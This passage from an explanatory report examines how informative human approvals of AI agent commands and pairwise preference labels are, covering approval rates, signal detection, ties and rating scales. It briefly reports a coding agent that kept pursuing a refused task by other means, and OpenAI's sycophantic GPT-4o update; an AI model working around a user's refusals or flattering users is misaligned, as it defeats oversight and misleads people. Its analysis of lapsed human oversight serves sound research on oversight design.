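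The AI reviewer also answered only allow or block, so the accept/reject format does not by itself make an approval uninformative. How informative an approval is depends on how differently the overseer treats safe and dangerous commands.

### How much an approval lowers the risk

Bayes' rule turns these rates into an estimate of what one approval is worth:

P(dangerous | approved) = P(approved | dangerous) × P(dangerous) / P(approved)

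Suppose that 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, that overseers catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones, and that they approve 97% of all prompts. Among a million prompts, 1,000 are dangerous, and overseers refuse 136 of these and approve 864. They approve 970,000 prompts in total, so an approval lowers the chance that a prompt is dangerous from 0.100% to 864 in 970,000, or about 0.089%.

The 97% comes from real users and the 13.6% from paid testers, while the 1 in 1,000 is an assumption. An approval multiplies the chance of danger by 0.864/0.97, or about 0.89, whatever the starting chance, so it removes about 11% of the risk. After 50 prompts, when testers caught about 5% of dangerous commands, it would remove about 2%. If people refused dangerous commands only as often as they refuse prompts in general, an approval would remove nothing.

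Refusals are more informative than approvals, but most have little to do with danger. In the example, overseers refuse 30,000 commands, of which 136 are dangerous. A refused command is therefore more than four times as likely to be dangerous as an average one, but over 99% of refused commands are harmless. Users can have good reasons to refuse a harmless command, such as wanting the agent to try another approach.

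### Failing to see danger and saying yes anyway

Some overseers approve a dangerous command because it looks the same to them as a safe one. Others could tell the difference but say yes unless something is glaringly wrong. *Signal detection theory*, a standard method in psychology, separates the two. It assumes that each prompt gives the overseer some impression of danger. Dangerous commands produce stronger impressions on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the overseer refuses whenever the impression passes a cut-off. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to AI models as overseers, defines *sensitivity* (d′) as how far apart flawed and sound work look to the overseer, and the *criterion* (c) as where the overseer draws the line. Both follow from two rates:

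d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of dangerous commands that the overseer refuses, and F is the share of harmless commands that the overseer refuses. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal distribution, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. An overseer who cannot tell dangerous commands from harmless ones has a d′ of 0. A positive c means the overseer leans towards approval.

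Anthropic has published H for its testers but not F, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity. If they also refused 13.6% of harmless prompts, d′ would be 0 and their refusals would be no better than chance. If they refused 3% of harmless prompts, as real users do, d′ would be about 0.8 and c about 1.5. If they refused only 1 harmless prompt in 1,000, d′ would be about 2.0 and c about 2.1, meaning they could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones fairly well but very rarely refused.

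*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment that provides both rates. Yan recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a trip budget. In one group, 34 participants had to allow or deny every action. They approved 96 of 238 unrequested actions (40.3%) and 94.1% of the necessary ones. The corresponding denial rates are H = 59.7% and F = 5.9%, which give a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.7. As a group, they distinguished the two kinds of action reasonably well and leaned towards approval.

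Some of their approvals may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travelers would welcome. Without that item, the approval rate for unrequested actions falls to 32%.

Other approvals conflicted with what people had said they wanted. Before the simulated day, participants judged example actions, and some said the assistant should never do certain things. A separate group then set standing rules for broad categories of action, and could choose to be prompted each time. When prompted about an unrequested action they had earlier marked "never", they approved it in 24 of 56 cases. They had already judged the action, so they probably recognized it. They may have changed their minds in context, or gone along with the assistant once it asked.

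To make the approvals easier to compare, we apply Bayes' rule to each set of rates with the same starting chance of 0.100%. For auto mode, the table combines the 89% catch rate with a result from a separate, earlier Anthropic test on 10,000 real actions, in which auto mode blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

| Overseer | Share of bad actions approved | Share of other actions approved | Chance that an approved action is bad |
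|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts, with real users' approval rate | About 95% | 97.0% | 0.098% |
| All of Anthropic's testers, with real users' approval rate | 86.4% | 97.0% | 0.089% |
| Yan's participants | 40.3% | 94.1% | 0.043% |
| Auto mode | 11.0% | 99.6% | 0.011% |

The rows describe different actions, so comparing them is not a fair way to rank the overseers. An unrequested insurance purchase is a different kind of mistake from a destructive command. Yan's participants also had no time to tire of the prompts, since they answered 18 in a few minutes.

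### Why a game full of threats is a different test

The largest collection of approval decisions comes from a browser game. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analyzed more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. Players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock and lost points both for approving threats and for blocking safe commands. On average they caught 66.3% of the threats, and 7% approved every prompt. Players caught every threat in 35.2% of plays, but they did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands in only 20.8% of plays. In the other plays where they caught every threat, they succeeded partly by blocking many commands, including more than one in five safe ones.

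Players caught threats far more often than Anthropic's testers did, but about 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and the players knew that they were looking for them. Both facts should change where a sensible person draws the line. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula for the best cut-off, which in terms of commands is:

β = [P(harmless) / P(dangerous)] × [(value of a right approval + cost of a wrong refusal) / (value of a right refusal + cost of a wrong approval)]

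The overseer should refuse a command when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a dangerous command as from a harmless one. If the two kinds of mistake matter equally, β is the ratio of harmless to dangerous commands. That ratio is about 1.9 in the game, which has 66 harmless commands for every 34 threats, but it is 999 when only 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous. A moderate suspicion that justifies refusal in the game would therefore be far too weak for a user with the same skill and stakes who sees dangerous commands that rarely.

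In practice, the stakes are seldom equal. If a wrong approval matters 500 times as much as a wrong refusal, β in the second case falls back to about 2. A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove carelessness. Approving most requests may be the right policy where danger is rare and mistakes do little harm, but reckless where a single command can destroy a database.

This defense is weaker for Anthropic's testers. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so anyone who read and understood them had strong evidence for rejecting them, even with a demanding cut-off. Inability also seems unlikely to explain the drop from 17% to 5%, since people do not forget within a session what a dangerous command looks like. The simplest explanation is that many testers did not read the prompt.

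Signal detection theory handles this possibility badly because it assumes that the overseer looks at every item. Someone who reads one prompt in seven and judges it perfectly will refuse no harmless commands but let about six in seven dangerous ones run. The formula would still give this person an excellent d′.

The distinction also matters for interface design, because a clearer description of a command's effects can help people who read the prompt but misunderstand it, not people who have stopped reading. A warning can make overseers refuse more often without making them better at recognizing danger. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the related point that AI decision aids can shift people's cut-off without changing their overall accuracy.

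### Answers without reasons

A refusal leaves the agent to work out what the overseer objected to. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a user who had refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on with the task by other means. The user could not tell whether the new approach respected the limits the refusals were meant to set. "No" could have meant that the command was a poor way to do the job, or that the agent should not attempt the job at all. The researchers suggest that interfaces should let users say which they mean.

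They also warn against learning permissions from repeated approvals. A system could stop asking after someone has approved the same kind of request 30 times. But if that person was tired or late for a deadline and approved the requests without reading them, the system would infer a standing preference that the person never had.

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's replies are also a two-way format, but nobody has to click them. The problem is that people who click may differ from those who don't, more than that people click by habit. Suppose a chatbot corrects a mistaken belief for 1,000 users, and 900 are glad and 100 annoyed. If 5% of the glad users click thumbs-up and half of the annoyed ones click thumbs-down, there will be 45 positive clicks and 50 negative ones. Training on those clicks would discourage a correction that 90% of users welcomed.

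A click also doesn't explain the user's reason, and it usually comes before the user knows how the advice turned out. This is part of what went wrong with the sycophantic GPT-4o update to ChatGPT described earlier. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In its second account, OpenAI said thumbs data is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believed that the clicks and the other changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

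OpenAI's checks before the launch relied partly on the same kind of answer. The company gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between replies and how much they used it. These users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers, who could describe their impressions in their own words, said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the model based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. Clicks from more users might not have helped, because people who enjoy flattery approve of it in a test as well as in training.

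OpenAI did not publish a comparison in which only the thumbs signal differed, so the episode does not measure a format effect.

### Asking what to choose and what to reject

An interface that offers two options can ask which one to accept or which one to reject. Logically, either answer implies the other, so if 64% of people would choose option B, 36% should reject it.

In 1993, the psychologist Eldar Shafir published evidence that people often give inconsistent answers when asked which option to choose and which to reject. In his best-known problem, which *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later* (Shafir and Cheek, 2024) revisits, people decide a custody case. Parent A is unremarkable, with average income and working hours and a reasonable rapport with the child. Parent B has an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but also minor health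 problems and a lot of work-related travel. When Shafir asked which parent should get custody, 64% picked Parent B. When he asked which should be denied custody, 55% also picked Parent B, so the two shares added up to 119% instead of 100%.

Shafir explained that people give more weight to features compatible with the task, much as they pay more attention to a gamble's prizes when they set a price for it. Strengths count for more when people look for reasons to choose an option, and weaknesses when they look for reasons to reject one. An option with more of both therefore gets extra votes whether people are choosing or rejecting.

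Later attempts to repeat the result mostly failed. A large international project called Many Labs 2 gave the custody problem to thousands of people in 2018. According to FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, an entry in an atlas of replications, the effect was small and in the opposite direction. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, then repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people recruited online. Seven of the problems had two options. For these, the table adds the share who chose the option with more strengths and weaknesses to the share who rejected it:

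| Problem | Shafir, 1993 | Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Parent for custody | 119% | 102% |
| Vacation spot | 115% | 96% |
| Course to take | 110% | 95% |
| Lottery, first pair | 125% | 113% |
| Lottery, second pair | 117% | 119% |
| Ice cream flavor | 117% | 103% |
| Candidate for office | 113% | 80% |

Only the two lottery pairs clearly replicated the original result. The candidate problem and the eighth problem, a choice among three lotteries, reversed it. The other four problems showed no reliable effect.

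Chandrashekar and colleagues found more support for another theory, *accentuation*, which the psychologist Douglas Wedell proposed in 1997. It holds that people feel a greater need to justify a choice than a rejection, so they give differences between the options more weight when choosing. The better option's lead is therefore larger when people choose than when they reject. The clearest cases in the replication fit this theory. Only 9% chose the candidate with more strengths and more weaknesses, but 29% kept that candidate when asked whom to reject. The equivalent option in the first lottery pair was popular, and 82% chose it while 69% kept it.

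Shafir and Cheek reply that the original problems no longer test the theory, because people now judge the parents' qualities differently. In their ratings, several qualities that had been neutral in the original tests, such as average working hours, were now clearly good. People rated frequent work travel as neutral in 2017 and as negative again in 2022. Shafir and Cheek therefore wrote two new versions of the custody problem, using current ratings to choose qualities that suited the theory. In the first, with 552 participants, 71% awarded custody to the parent with more strengths and more weaknesses, and 57% denied custody to the same parent, for a total of 128%. In the second, with 564 participants, the total was 119%.

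They accept that accentuation and simple mistakes can also contribute. But misreading alone is not a plausible explanation for the 128%. If 71% favor a parent, 29% should deny that parent custody. Misreading "deny" as "award" could raise that share to 57% only if two-thirds of the group made the mistake.

The new experiments are good evidence that people can decide differently when asked to reject an option than when asked to choose one. They are weaker evidence that this happens often, because Shafir and Cheek selected the descriptions to meet the theory's conditions. Changed meanings explain some of the failures better than others. Attitudes to working parents have shifted since 1993, but there is less reason to think that attitudes to ice cream flavors have.

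For an overseer of AI agents, the closest equivalent to Parent B is a plan with large benefits and large risks. One plan for the crowded server might free most of the disk but restart the database, while another frees a little space and touches nothing important. Overseers might pick the first plan both when asked which plan to run and when asked which to block. Experiments about parents and lotteries don't establish that overseers would do this, but a developer can easily test it by randomly assigning half of the overseers to each question. If the shares that pick the first plan in the two groups add up to clearly more or less than 100%, the way the question was asked affected the overseers' answers.

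## Choosing between two answers: what the choice leaves out

A pairwise choice leaves out how much better the winning answer was and whether either answer was good enough. Developers can often do without this information, but they need it when a change improves a model's answer to one question and worsens its answer to another, or when overseers disagree.

### One overseer and several prompts

Overseers compare answers one prompt at a time, but a developer has to choose a single model for all prompts. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates the problem with two models that differ on three prompts. On a medical question, Model A avoids a dangerous error that Model B makes. On the other two prompts, Model B has better spelling and style. Suppose avoiding the medical error is worth 100 units to the developer and each improvement in style is worth 0.2. Model B wins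 two of the three comparisons, but Model A is better overall by 99.6 units. An algorithm given only the three choices cannot determine that Model A is better.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the most preferred model if its only information about preferences is ordinal. The proof needs only two models and two prompts, with each model giving the better answer to a different prompt. Two developers can agree on which answer is better for each prompt but still want different models, because one cares more about the first prompt and the other cares more about the second. Their choices produce identical datasets, so any algorithm will give both developers the same model, and one of them will get the wrong one. Collecting more comparisons does not help, because the two developers would agree on every comparison.

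The result applies both to training with a reward model and to *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a common method that trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model. The result shows that no method always succeeds, but it does not show how often methods fail. For example, if one model gives the better answer to every prompt, choices are enough to identify it.

Real training involves trade-offs between prompts. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples during a DPO run. The model became better at favoring the chosen answers overall but worse on 27% of the examples. In another test, labelers compared answers to three prompts and then said which of two models they preferred overall. DPO favored the preferred model in 83% of 401 cases. Choices alone therefore usually led DPO to favor the preferred model in this simple setting, but a developer would still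 want to know whether the other 17% included the medical errors.

### Why vote counts do not measure importance

The Bradley–Terry model turns the frequency of choices into differences between scores, but the frequency mostly reflects how easily overseers can tell which answer is better, rather than how much better it is. Whitfill and Slocum compare a pair of answers that differ only by a corrected spelling mistake with a pair in which one answer replaces the other's dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the corrected answer in both pairs. If 99 overseers out of 100 do so, the model fits a difference of about 4.6 points to each pair, because σ(4.6) is about 0.99.

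Training then pushes equally hard to correct a typo and an error that could kill someone. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for the ideal result of training against a reward model. Under that formula, if the penalty on moving away from the starting model has a weight of 1, a reward difference of 4.6 points multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by about 99.

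Developers also rarely have the frequencies. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) reports that overseers typically compare each answer with only one other. A dataset of 10,000 answers would then contain 5,000 comparisons. That is far too few to estimate a separate score for each answer, because the number needed grows in proportion to N log N, where N is the number of answers. Public rankings of whole models have far more comparisons for each item they score. In one analysis of the Arena site, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model.

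A reward model fills in missing comparisons by learning from similar answers. It can learn that overseers usually prefer correct spelling and usually prefer correct medical advice. But even if it learns both patterns perfectly, it will reproduce how often overseers make each choice, and those frequencies are nearly the same.

Sun and colleagues partly defend this format by arguing that a reward model only has to put several answers to one prompt in the right order to pick the best, so the size of the differences does not matter. This is a good argument when a system generates ten answers to a medical question and shows the user the one with the highest score. It is weaker for training, where the size of each difference affects how much the model changes and which prompts improve at the expense of others.

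### Many overseers and the distortion ratio

When overseers disagree, the strength of their preferences matters even for a single prompt. Choosing the answer that most people prefer can leave people worse off on average if the majority barely cares and the minority cares a great deal. The *distortion ratio*, from social choice theory (the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions), measures this loss. It is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves from limited feedback. A ratio of 1 means nothing was lost, and a ratio of 2 means people got half the average utility they could have had.

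*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) applies this measure to pairwise choices. It assumes that each answer gives each user a utility between 0 and 1. Each user chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model, picking A over B with probability σ(β × (u(A) − u(B))), where u is that user's utility. The higher β is, the more consistently users choose the answer they prefer. When β is 5, a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99.3% of the time. Each user makes only one comparison, but the training method can use comparisons from any number of users.

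Even then, when there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

At β = 5, this is about 2.53. In the worst case, then, users get only about 39% of the best achievable average utility.

The proof constructs a population in which the best answer looks like all the others. In a version with round numbers, there are 1,000 users, 100 possible answers and β = 5. For 200 of the users, answer A has a utility of 1 and every other answer has a utility of 0. For the other 800, A has a utility of 0 and every other answer has a utility of 0.1. A's average utility is therefore 0.20, while that of every other answer is 0.08.

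When users compare A with any other answer, the 200 enthusiasts pick A 99.3% of the time and the other 800 pick it about 37.8% of the time, so A receives 50.1% of the votes. Votes between any two of the other 99 answers split evenly, since nobody prefers one to another. A tiny change in the size of the groups makes every comparison an exact tie. Then no method can find A except by guessing, and a guess almost always picks an answer worth 0.08, which gives a distortion of about 2.5.

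The information disappears because the vote split does not move away from even in proportion to how much people care. The enthusiasts care ten times as much as the others, but their votes are only about four times as far from an even split (49 percentage points, compared with 12). If the probability of choosing an answer rose linearly with the difference in utility, enough votes would reveal which answer had the highest average utility.

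The bound also gets worse as people become more consistent. People sometimes pick the answer they like less, and they do so more often when their preference is mild, so the frequency of these slips reveals something about the preference's strength. When people hardly ever slip, a mild preference and a strong one produce the same votes.

If each user makes more than one comparison, a method could notice that the people who choose A in one comparison also choose it in others. Even then, Gölz and colleagues show that the same bound applies to a broad class of methods, including both of the ones they compare.

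### Reward models and Nash learning

One of those methods is ordinary reward-model training. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and complete freedom in assigning scores, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by the *Borda rule*, an 18th-century voting method. An answer's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins against randomly drawn rivals. The two rankings match because, when the reward model fits the data as well as it can, each answer's predicted share of wins equals its actual share. Otherwise, adjusting the answer's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted share, so the scores are in the same order as the actual shares.

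*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people prefer red to green and green to blue, while three prefer blue to red and red to green. The Borda rule counts each colour's wins across all pairs, which gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins even though three of the five people put blue first. Without green, blue would have beaten red by three votes to two. An answer that nobody likes best can therefore decide which of the others wins. This matters in practice for language models because they often produce many near-copies of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues warn that adding near-copies can change the scores.

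The other method, *Nash learning*, doesn't use scores. It treats alignment as a game in which two players each propose an answer, and the player whose answer more users prefer wins. The method looks for a strategy that no other strategy beats on average, which may mean choosing at random among several answers. Voting theorists call the result a *maximal lottery*. In the color example, it always picks blue, because blue beats each of the other colors three to two.

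The rankings alone don't show whether the Borda rule made a mistake by not choosing blue, because they don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose the three people who put blue first like red almost as much, and the other two cannot stand blue. Red then gives the group a higher average utility. If instead the three strongly want blue and the other two only mildly prefer red, blue is better, even though the rankings are the same. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favoring answers that are broadly acceptable over answers that divide people. This can protect a minority from an answer it hates, but critics object that it also favors bland answers.

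Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee. The Borda rule does worse. The table gives the figures that follow from their formulas when no penalty keeps the model close to its starting point:

| β | How often a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 | Distortion that Nash learning guarantees | Upper limit on distortion for the Borda rule |
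|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The true worst case for the Borda rule lies between the values in the last two columns. For large β, it is at least about twice as bad as the worst case for Nash learning.

Reward-model training can do far worse with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, and its distortion can grow exponentially with β. Suppose that users nearly always compare answers A and B with a third answer, C, and hardly ever with each other. Most users love C and like A a little, while a tiny minority wants only B. A and B both usually lose to C, but B's few supporters choose it almost every time, so B can lose slightly less often than A and receive a higher score. If the starting model almost never produces C, the penalty keeps it that way. Training then leads the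 model to favor B over A, even though hardly anyone wants B. Nash learning keeps its guarantee in this case too.

### What the worst case means in practice

These bounds describe the most unfavorable population the researchers could construct. They do not show that reward-model training usually loses most of the available utility. Calculating the loss for a real system would require knowing its users' utilities. The exponential result also depends on a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model produces. Developers often reduce this mismatch by collecting comparisons of answers from the model they are about to train. With no mismatch, Gölz and colleagues prove only the milder lower bound.

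The outcome also depends on how developers prepare the data. Many collect several votes on each pair and train the reward model only on the majority verdict. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda rule with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. In the color example, this changes the winner from red to blue. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that reward-model training also respects majorities when only one evaluator labels each comparison.

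Some failures come from the reward model rather than the choices. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove that a reward model of limited complexity can score B above A even when every voter prefers A. The model cannot fit all the comparisons, and comparisons that appear often can outweigh the one everyone agrees on. In an idealized setting, selecting the comparisons better fixes this for the simplest reward models without changing the response format.

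The lower bound is different because neither a better algorithm nor more one-off votes can remove it. A developer who worries about a passionate minority has to collect another kind of information, such as how much people would pay for an improvement. Nash learning is not a complete answer either. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that Nash learning's guarantee covers only the average over the whole population. A model could therefore meet the guarantee while serving one subgroup of users badly.

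### When both answers are equally good, or both are bad

An overseer who finds two answers equally good but cannot say so must pick one anyway. When each pair has only one label, this arbitrary pick looks the same in the dataset as a real preference. If overseers tend to break ties the same way, for instance by picking the longer answer, the reward model can learn that habit as a preference.

When both answers are bad, an overseer may still clearly prefer the less harmful one. Training then moves the model towards that answer, even though the overseer would not have wanted anyone to receive it. A "both are bad" button would have let the hundred overseers in the log-file example reject both plans, though the developer would not have learned from it what they wanted instead.

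People often call a comparison a tie or say that both answers are bad when they have those options. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed about 1.8 million votes on Arena from May 2023 to August 2024. Visitors called 18.7% of the comparisons a tie and said that both answers were bad in another 17.0%. A two-way choice would have forced them to pick a winner in more than a third of the comparisons.

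The study also shows that the share of "both are bad" votes can change without a similar change in which model voters choose. The researchers looked at models that stayed the same throughout, so changes in the models could not explain changes in the votes. Fourteen pairs of these models received at least 50 votes in each of 2023 and 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But when voters did pick a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start.

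The same trend appeared when the researchers compared each voter's later votes with their earlier ones, and it remained after they accounted for changes in the prompts and the website. They think people's standards rose as AI improved, although they cannot tell from the votes whether people wanted more from an answer or had become better at noticing flaws. A forced choice would have hidden this trend. But a developer who combined "both are bad" votes from different years would be mixing different standards.

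Arena voters can press only one of four buttons, so someone who thinks that A is better and that both answers are bad has to decide which judgment to report. The additional "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner, while the share of ties hardly changed, so the site was probably losing real comparisons. Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest asking two questions about every pair, one that forces a choice and one about whether the answers are acceptable.

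### What happens to the ties

Collecting ties helps only if the rating method handles them sensibly. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software behind Arena's leaderboards, uses a Bradley–Terry model, which doesn't account for ties. The site used to count each tie as both a win and a loss, which pulls the two models' ratings together. Chen, Zheng and Zhu do something similar in their ratings, counting both ties and "both are bad" votes as half a win for each side, so two perfect answers have the same effect as two useless ones.

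Other leaderboards, such as the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems' *Model Rankings*, leave ties out of their win rates. Suppose one model wins 300 comparisons, another wins 200, and 500 end in a tie. Counting ties as half a win gives the first model a win rate of 55%, and leaving them out gives it 60%. On the Elo scale, which is used for chess ratings, its lead is about 35 points with the ties and 70 points without them. In the Arena data, the treatment of ties made little difference to the order of the models, and ratings with and without ties had a correlation of 0.999.

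Treating a draw as evidence that two models are equally good may be a mistake. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three sets of Arena comparisons in which 30–40% of the results were draws. They used each of four rating systems to predict the next result, then repeated the test without updating the ratings after a draw. Skipping these updates improved predictions by 0.5% to 3% on average, depending on the system. Skipping the same number of updates at random had almost no effect, so having fewer updates does not explain the improvement.

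The draws had more to do with the questions than with the models. Very easy questions were 37% more likely to end in a draw, and questions with a purely objective answer were 35% more likely to. The gap between the models' ratings made very little difference. If two chatbots give the correct capital of France, a draw is an accurate judgment of their answers, but it contains almost no information about which would write a better essay.

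Training has the opposite problem, because developers often discard ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that Meta's Llama 3 team removed pairs with similar answers before running DPO. They found that this made sense for ordinary DPO, since adding nearly equal pairs made models worse at translation and summarization. DPO needs a winner for every pair, so even these pairs had to have a winner and a loser, though the two answers barely differed.

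They then replaced the Bradley–Terry model with two older models that give ties a probability of their own. In one of them, the Rao–Kupper model from 1967, an overseer declares a winner only when the difference between the answers seems larger than some threshold:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) − α)

The threshold α determines how common ties are. Chen, Yang and colleagues set it to about 1.1, which makes equally good answers tie half the time. An answer that scores one point higher than its rival then wins 47.5% of the time, ties 41.5% and loses 11%. Under the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, it would win 73% of the time and lose the rest. Training on a tie now helps keep the two scores close together, and adding ties no longer made the models worse.

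The ties in these experiments did not come from people. For translation, the researchers created them by pairing the two outputs with the closest automatic quality scores. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also reports benefits from modeling ties, but no human-labeled ties were available because they are expensive to collect. *Reward Lightning* (2026), on video generation, reports that ordinary Bradley–Terry training often gave tied videos clearly different scores, while a version that models ties brought their scores close together.

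None of this deals with pairs in which both answers are bad. A model with ties can learn that two dangerous answers are about equally good, but it can't learn to give them low scores unless the data also connect them to answers that people found acceptable.

### Is a choice easier and more consistent?

Despite these gaps, developers have good reasons to ask for pairwise choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, gives the standard argument that people can often compare two answers more easily and reliably than they can score one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that comparisons are simple and fit naturally with statistical models of choice. An overseer also doesn't have to explain what makes a good answer or learn what a 4 out of 5 means.

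The Arena results support the point about scales. Voters' idea of an acceptable answer changed within months, but this did not affect which of two answers they preferred. A developer who combines choices from different years can therefore be more confident that the choices mean the same thing. Giving everyone one vote per pair also avoids asking how strongly different people feel. But it counts an enthusiast's vote the same as a nearly indifferent person's, which is how A could be the best of 100 answers and still look average.

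Choosing may save little time, because an overseer has to read both answers first. When Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers to add an amount of money to each choice, the labelers estimated that this took only 6–10% longer than choosing alone. Choosing between two long answers may even take longer than judging one, since there is twice as much to read.

The evidence on consistency only partly supports the standard argument. In *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), five people judged AI-generated videos in two ways. They agreed 77% of the time when they passed or failed one video at a time, and 55% of the time when they compared two. These percentages exaggerate the difference, because the published statistics imply that the comparison task had at least four possible answers, which makes agreement by chance less likely. But agreement was still higher with the pass/fail format, at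 0.49 versus 0.35, on a measure that corrects for chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The task probably suited the pass/fail format because the researchers gave people specific criteria, such as whether a body was deformed or an object moved in a physically impossible way. Someone can often spot a sixth finger without seeing another video. Deciding which of two deformed hands is worse is harder, and people may reasonably disagree about it. For a poem or a piece of advice, which has no such checklist, comparisons could easily be more consistent. Pass/fail answers can also be consistent but leave out useful information. If five people agree that two excellent videos both pass, a developer still doesn't know which is better.

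Lian and colleagues use pass/fail verdicts in a method built for choices. They pair each passing video with failing ones, including videos made from other prompts, and count the passing video as the winner. They also pair passing videos with each other and count these pairs as ties. They do not count two failures as a tie, because one may be much worse than the other. The reward model can then learn to score acceptable videos above unacceptable ones across all prompts, which it cannot learn from choices between two answers to the same prompt. But the verdicts provide no evidence about which of two failures is worse, and the model learns to treat all passing videos as equally good.

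## Rating scales, and why ratings and choices disagree

Unlike a pass/fail verdict, a scale such as 1 to 7 can separate an adequate answer from an excellent one. But each overseer needs a private standard for what a 5 is. Suppose a strict overseer would give answer A a 4 and answer B a 3, while a lenient one would give them 7 and 6. If the strict overseer rates only A and the lenient one rates only B, B gets the higher rating, 6 to 4. Yet both overseers would pick A in a direct comparison, where general strictness or leniency makes no difference.

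Overseers also have to decide when to use the ends of the scale. Someone who has already given an answer a 7, the top rating, cannot record that the next one is better. Finally, they have to round. If an overseer thinks two answers are worth 5.4 and 4.6, both become a 5 and the 0.8 difference disappears. If they are worth 4.6 and 4.4, they become a 5 and a 4, so a difference of 0.2 becomes a full point.

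### How often ratings and choices conflict

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared ratings with choices for the same AI answers. They used Alpaca-7B, a small language model, to generate five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo then scored answers one at a time from 1 to 7 and, separately, picked the better answer from each pair. Paid workers did the same for 500 of the pairs and the 1,000 answers in them. Both the workers and GPT-3.5-Turbo were told to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness.

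To compare the formats, the researchers turned the ratings into rankings. An answer with a 5 beat an answer with a 4, and equal scores counted as a tie. For the human data, they combined three workers' judgments on each question by averaging and rounding the ratings and taking the majority choice. Rounding can create more ties. For example, ratings of 6, 5 and 5 for one answer and 5, 5 and 4 for another both become a 5.

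Ties in the choices meant different things for people and for the model. Workers had a button for "equally good/bad", with a note to use it sparingly. GPT-3.5-Turbo had to pick a winner, but the researchers showed it every pair twice, in both orders, and recorded a tie if it changed its pick.

| Result for the same pair | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (about 42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats agreed | 40.6% | 42.0% |
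| One format gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| The formats gave opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The two formats disagreed on nearly 60% of pairs for both people and the model, though in most of these disagreements one format produced a tie. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed in about 34% of cases for people and 38% for the model.

For people, the 60% overstates the effect of the format because one group of 13 workers gave the ratings and another group of 13 made the choices, so some of the disagreement must come from differences between the groups. Bansal and colleagues also compared one worker's choices with the combined choices of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same scoring rule, agreement between the ratings and choices in the table is 63.1% (40.6% plus half of 45.0%).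 Ratings and choices therefore disagreed about as much as different workers' choices did. Part of the disagreement may still be a format effect, because the ratings and choices each combine three people's answers, which should remove some of the noise in a single worker's choices.

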